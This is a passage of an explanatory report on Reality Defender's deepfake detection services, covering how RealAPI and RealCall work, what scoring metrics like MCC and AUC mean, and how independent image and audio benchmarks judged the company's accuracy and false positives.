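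Their main measure is the attack prevention rate, the share of attacks that the defense stops before the victim complies. Suppose a bank stages 100 fraudulent calls and its detector flags 90. If 20 of those alerts arrive after the transfer and agents ignore another 15, the detection rate is 90% but the prevention rate is 55%. A bank could reach 100% by interrupting every call, so Ho and colleagues also measure the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention. They propose two further measures: how quickly the defense intervenes, and what share of its interventions are justified at a realistic rate of attacks.

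The proposal also covers human liars, because the evidence can include the conversation itself. A defense might check whether the caller has authority to make the request, whether the request departs from normal procedure, and whether the caller uses urgency to discourage verification. Ho and colleagues cite an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked a question based on shared knowledge. They have not yet shown that people or models can label such signs consistently in real calls. But their measures of prevention don't depend on those labels, and a bank could apply these measures to RealCall now.

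### RealScan and RealAPI

Customers checking files rather than live calls can use RealScan or RealAPI. RealScan is a website where a person can upload up to ten files at a time and download a PDF report, according to Essig's *Introduction to RealAPI*. RealAPI lets a company's own software submit files automatically, which suits a bank that receives thousands of selfies a day.

A check through RealAPI takes four steps:

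1. The bank's software sends the name of the file, along with a secret key that identifies the account. RealAPI replies with a temporary upload address and a request ID.
2. The software sends the selfie to that address.
3. It asks for the result, quoting the request ID, and repeats the question until the analysis is complete. The bank can also arrange for RealAPI to notify it.
4. It reads two fields in the reply: the overall status, such as AUTHENTIC, SUSPICIOUS or FAKE, and the ensemble's final score.

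The reply also contains each model's result and, for images that a model classifies as fake, a heatmap of the areas that contributed. If a video has a soundtrack, the reply may include a second request ID for the audio, which the bank has to use to look up that result separately.

The company also offers code libraries that perform these steps in five programming languages. The libraries return scores from 0 to 1, whereas the direct interface uses 0 to 100. A developer who switched from the direct interface to a library and kept a threshold of 70 would never flag anything. Customers can report mistakes through a feedback function. Reality Defender's *Create User Feedback* describes this function but doesn't say whether the reports help retrain the models.

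RealAPI accepts the common image and audio formats, MP4 and MOV video, and plain text. Audio files can be up to 20 MB and videos up to 250 MB. The company gives the image limit as 50 MB in one place and 10 MB in another. RealAPI can also fetch posts from six social networks, including YouTube, TikTok and X.

The company opened RealAPI to the public in August 2025 with 50 free scans a month, Biometric Update reported. The free plan originally covered audio and images, and the developer documentation still lists both. But according to an update to Colman's *Reality Defender Launches Free Access to Deepfake Detection API*, the plan covers only images as of 5 November 2026. To test voice detection, developers now need a paid plan or a trial arranged with the sales team.

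### When there is no verdict

Some files get no verdict. RealAPI returns NOT_APPLICABLE when a file has a property known to reduce accuracy. For images, the stated reason is a missing or too-small face. For audio, the reasons are a length under 1.5 seconds, more than one speaker, too much noise, a dial tone or music, and an unsupported language. RealAPI gives no reasons for video. UNABLE_TO_EVALUATE means that processing failed, usually because it took too long, and the customer can try again.

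RealCall returns "inconclusive" for similar reasons, and when it has processed enough speech but still can't decide. It gives a problem such as noise or silence as the main cause only if that problem affected more than half of the segments. If several problems together affected most of the call, it gives the reason as "mixed".

Refusing to score a poor recording is better than guessing, but a fraudster can produce a poor recording on purpose. Playing a clone over street noise, or with a second voice in the background, might prevent the system from scoring the call. Letting such callers through would help the fraudster, but refusing them would also turn away real customers on bad lines. Reality Defender tells customers to agree in advance on a review or verification procedure for uncertain results. A bank could also call back the number on file here, since that doesn't depend on the quality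 of the original call.

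## How accurate is it when outsiders test it?

Outside researchers have tested Reality Defender's image detection at least twice. It had the highest accuracy of nine commercial tools in one study and ranked second of 36 systems in another. In the one outside test of its audio detection, the software labelled more than half of the genuine recordings fake. All three tests used recorded files, not live calls.

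### How researchers score detectors

Accuracy is the share of files that a detector labels correctly. It can be misleading when a test contains far more fakes than genuine files. If 79 of 100 images are fake, a program that labels every image as fake is 79% accurate, even though it cannot tell fake images from genuine ones.

Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of genuine files that it correctly leaves alone. The always-fake program has a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error in one number:

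MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes caught, FN is the number of fakes missed, TN is the number of genuine files left alone, and FP is the number of genuine files wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing and a program that labels every file fake both score about 0.

These measures all depend on the threshold, but AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes if its threshold is poorly chosen.

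### Political images from social media

Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images posted between 2018 and September 2025 (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2025). Ten professional annotators judged each image by eye. Specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful cases against fact-checking sites and other evidence. The team ran Reality Defender on 15 September 2025.

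Reality Defender had the highest accuracy, at 93.51%. Incode followed with 91.07%, but that figure excludes the images it rejected. Reality Defender's AUC was 95.82%, slightly below the 96.15% of a tool called Is It AI. Reality Defender's false acceptance rate, the share of fakes it labelled real, was 5.53%.

The number of genuine images is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report 18 genuine images and 214 fakes, but one model in the study called every image fake and scored 86.21%, which requires 32 genuine images and 200 fakes. With 214 fakes, it would have scored 92%, just below Reality Defender's score.

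The split of 200 fakes and 32 genuine images also fits Reality Defender's results. Its percentages match 216 correct answers out of 231, with 11 of 199 fakes missed and 4 of 32 genuine images wrongly flagged, for a recall of about 94% and a specificity of 87.5%. These counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and imply that one fake was not scored.

By the same arithmetic, Is It AI and another tool, AI or Not, each appear to have missed 24 fakes, and AI or Not appears to have flagged one genuine image while Is It AI flagged none. Reality Defender therefore came first partly because most of the images were fake, so accuracy depended mainly on catching fakes. With the same error rates on a set that was half genuine, Reality Defender would be 91% accurate, AI or Not 92% and Is It AI 94%. The test had only about 32 genuine images, so those differences could easily be due to chance,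 and Lin and colleagues discourage readers from using the results to pick a best tool.

The annotators were instructed to label memes, cartoons and simple Photoshop edits as fake, so some of Reality Defender's misses may be edits that it doesn't try to detect. But most of the fakes dated from 2023 and 2024 and had circulated publicly, so vendors could have trained on some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 96.63% on the same images. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models like GPT-5 benefit from looking things up online, which would help with well-known fakes.

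Reality Defender has worked with Purdue on ICLAD, its experimental audio method, but Lin and colleagues declare no competing interests and say they got their own access to the tools for the reported results.

The video test included only Incode, AI or Not and Hive, and the paper doesn't explain why Reality Defender is absent. All three were less accurate than labelling every video fake would have been, even though AI or Not had done well on images. Reality Defender's image result is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects fake video.

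### A small set of difficult images

For VendorBench-100, published in July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues chose 79 fake and 21 genuine images that they expected to be difficult for detectors. The fakes included face swaps on genuine selfies, stills from video generators, talking avatars, and real photographs with a small area altered by a phone's AI editor. Of the 100 images, 78 measured 256 pixels or less on their longer side, which removes much of the fine detail that detectors use. The researchers gave the files neutral numbered names so that the filenames would not reveal which images were fake.

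Reality Defender came second of 36 systems by MCC. The other 35 included general-purpose AI models and free detectors as well as these four commercial services:

| Service | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | MCC | AUC | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 0.876 | 0.979 | 0.2 s |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.646 | 0.890 | 21.9 s |
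| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.322 | 0.923 | 5.3 s |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.290 | 0.900 | 1.7 s |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.258 | 0.702 | 1.1 s |

The counts are calculated from the published rates. Reality Defender's accuracy was 85%, six points above that of a program that labels everything fake, but the two differ widely in Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Google's Gemini came third overall, with an MCC of 0.389.

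TruthScan and Hive had slightly higher AUCs than Reality Defender but caught only about a third of the fakes, because Deshmukh and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every system and most fakes scored below that on those two. With a lower threshold, either service might match Reality Defender's results. Reality Defender's second place owes a good deal to how well the 0.5 threshold suited its scores. The result is still useful to a customer who never adjusts the threshold, but the test ignored the "suspicious" band that Reality Defender's own labels include around the middle of the scale.

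These results could have differed considerably by chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 74–90% for Reality Defender's recall and 71–97% for its specificity. Even these ranges assume a random sample, but the researchers picked each image by hand and ran each system once. They describe the set as a stress test and warn against treating its results as a measure of accuracy in everyday use.

The researchers don't break down Reality Defender's results by type of fake, so a customer worried about face swaps can't tell whether the 13 misses were face swaps or retouched photographs. Their paper contains no statement about funding or competing interests.

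Reality Defender was also the slowest of the five commercial services, at almost 22 seconds per image. That would be acceptable for an investigator checking a few files but awkward for a bank whose customer is waiting to open an account.

False positives are the biggest gap in the image evidence. On the reconstructed Purdue counts, the two studies together included only 53 genuine images, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged six of them (11%). A bank that checks mostly genuine selfies would want a much lower rate. The company may achieve one on ordinary selfies, but neither study can show it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen genuine images and no false positives.

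### The audio test that a competitor publicised

In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Reality Defender was 71.3% accurate on audio and wrongly flagged 53.7% of genuine recordings. Ahmed is chief executive of Resemble AI, which sells a rival detector and makes voice-cloning software. Resemble AI's detector came first in the test, with 98.1% accuracy.

Ahmed took the figures from a test by Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* presents the test as neutral, but Resemble AI has used Podonos to evaluate its own speech generator, Chatterbox Turbo, and the fakes in the test include speech from Chatterbox. This may have helped Resemble AI, because a company should find its own generator's output easier to detect. It doesn't explain Reality Defender's poor result, because Reality Defender missed only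 3.6% of the fakes and did badly on the genuine recordings.

Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, the project's public description, reports using 4,524 English clips in six file formats, half genuine and half fake. The genuine clips come from three public speech collections, two of them drawn from audiobooks. About 25 voice generators produced the fakes, including ElevenLabs and F5-TTS. Podonos sent the clips to RealAPI, which rejected 779 of them, mostly or entirely because they were shorter than 1.5 seconds. Reality Defender flagged about 1,000 of the roughly 1,900 genuine clips that remained.

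Chance can't explain a rate like that across so many clips, but the threshold might. Ahmed says Podonos used each vendor's default settings, but Podonos doesn't explain how it treated Reality Defender's "suspicious" label. If it counted every suspicious clip as fake, some of the false positives were clips that Reality Defender had only flagged for a second look. Podonos also publishes no AUC, so readers can't tell from its results whether a higher threshold would have fixed the problem or whether the scores of genuine and fake clips overlapped too much.

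The clips were also short. Podonos' timing figures imply that those Reality Defender scored averaged about four seconds, so many of them would have filled only one of the three-second segments that its audio models examine. A longer recording gives the software more segments to compare.

Clip length also affects the speed result. RealAPI took 5.7 seconds per clip on average, about one and a half times the length of the clip. This doesn't support Ahmed's conclusion that Reality Defender can't keep up with a live voice, because the measurement covers the whole exchange with a service for uploaded files. A fixed delay of several seconds is also much larger relative to a four-second clip than to a five-minute one. RealCall receives audio continuously and might be faster or slower.

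Podonos soon doubled the number of systems to 16, and its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* ranks Reality Defender seventh, behind six other commercial detectors. Reality Defender's figures are identical to those in the first release, down to the average delay in milliseconds, so Podonos probably reused the old results. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* also repeats Podonos' numbers and adds no separate evidence.

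DFBench (2025), another public ranking, also uses 4,524 speech files in the same six formats, so it may share Podonos' data, though neither organisation says so. Several research models on DFBench show the same pattern of false positives as Reality Defender. One labelled 96.5% of the fakes correctly but only 49.6% of the genuine files. If the data are the same, something in the genuine clips, perhaps their conversion between formats, may lead many detectors to mistake them for fakes. However, Resemble AI labelled 94.4% of DFBench's genuine files correctly, so it is possible to classify them accurately.

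A second audio test by someone with no connection to a vendor would settle much of this, but none seems to exist. Reality Defender isn't listed in DFBench or among the three commercial systems in *Speech DF Arena*, an academic ranking. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for running a detector on 28 audio datasets. Its first author is affiliated with Reality Defender, but the team tried the toolkit on a publicly available detector, not the company's product. If Reality Defender wants to answer Podonos, the toolkit gives it a convenient way to test its audio models on public data.

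### The company's case against benchmarks

Lisle, Reality Defender's chief technology officer, argues in *Why Lab Benchmarks Fail Real-World Deepfake Detection* that tests like these measure the wrong thing. Lisle's main objections are that a fixed set of fakes quickly becomes outdated as new generators appear, and that laboratory recordings lack the compression and background noise of real calls.

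Both objections have some merit. *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, the research on telephone audio that Male cites, supports the second. But the objections apply to some tests of Reality Defender more than others. Lin and colleagues used images that social networks had already compressed, and Podonos used recent voice generators. The Purdue result is more than a year old, so its age is a fair complaint, but the product could have become better or worse since then.

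Podonos' genuine clips do lack the conditions of a phone call. But Lisle calls the laboratory "the best case" and production "the worst case", and on that view a false positive rate of 53.7% on studio-quality speech should be alarming. A better defence would be that Reality Defender tuned its models for phone calls, so they misread clean speech as synthetic. Lisle describes detectors that are trained on clean data and fail on noisy calls, and detectors tuned for noisy calls could also fail on clean speech.

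The company's own figures from the global bank partly support this defence. RealCall flagged about 960 of 1.7 million calls. At Podonos' false positive rate, it would have flagged more than 900,000, or about 1,500 for each of the 600 staff who received alerts. Even if the published count leaves out alerts that staff dismissed, it is hard to believe they dismissed that many. RealCall's false positive rate at the bank was therefore almost certainly lower than the rate Podonos found. RealAPI may still produce false positives at Podonos' rate when a journalist uploads a clean four-second recording.

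Lisle also cites *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test by Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) on deepfakes that circulated online. According to Lisle, leading commercial detectors were about 78% accurate on it. Lisle uses this to argue for running several models in parallel, as Reality Defender does, but doesn't say whether Reality Defender was among the detectors tested. The figure is evidence that the task is difficult, but it can't show that Reality Defender does it better than its competitors.

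Lisle sensibly tells buyers to ask vendors for their false positive rates at production volume, but doesn't give one for Reality Defender. If benchmarks are as unrepresentative as Lisle says, results from real deployments matter more. The company could publish those results, including how many genuine calls it flagged and how many known fakes it missed, and explain how it determined which calls were fake.

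In June 2026 the research firm Gartner named Reality Defender a "Market Shaper", which is an assessment of its market position, not a test of its detection.

### What outsiders have not tested

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Reality Defender's video models, its text model, its handling of Spanish speech, or RealCall and RealMeeting, the products for which speed and poor sound matter most. Neither image study reports whether RealScan's optional metadata and Context Aware checks were used, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. No outsider has checked whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of a fake.
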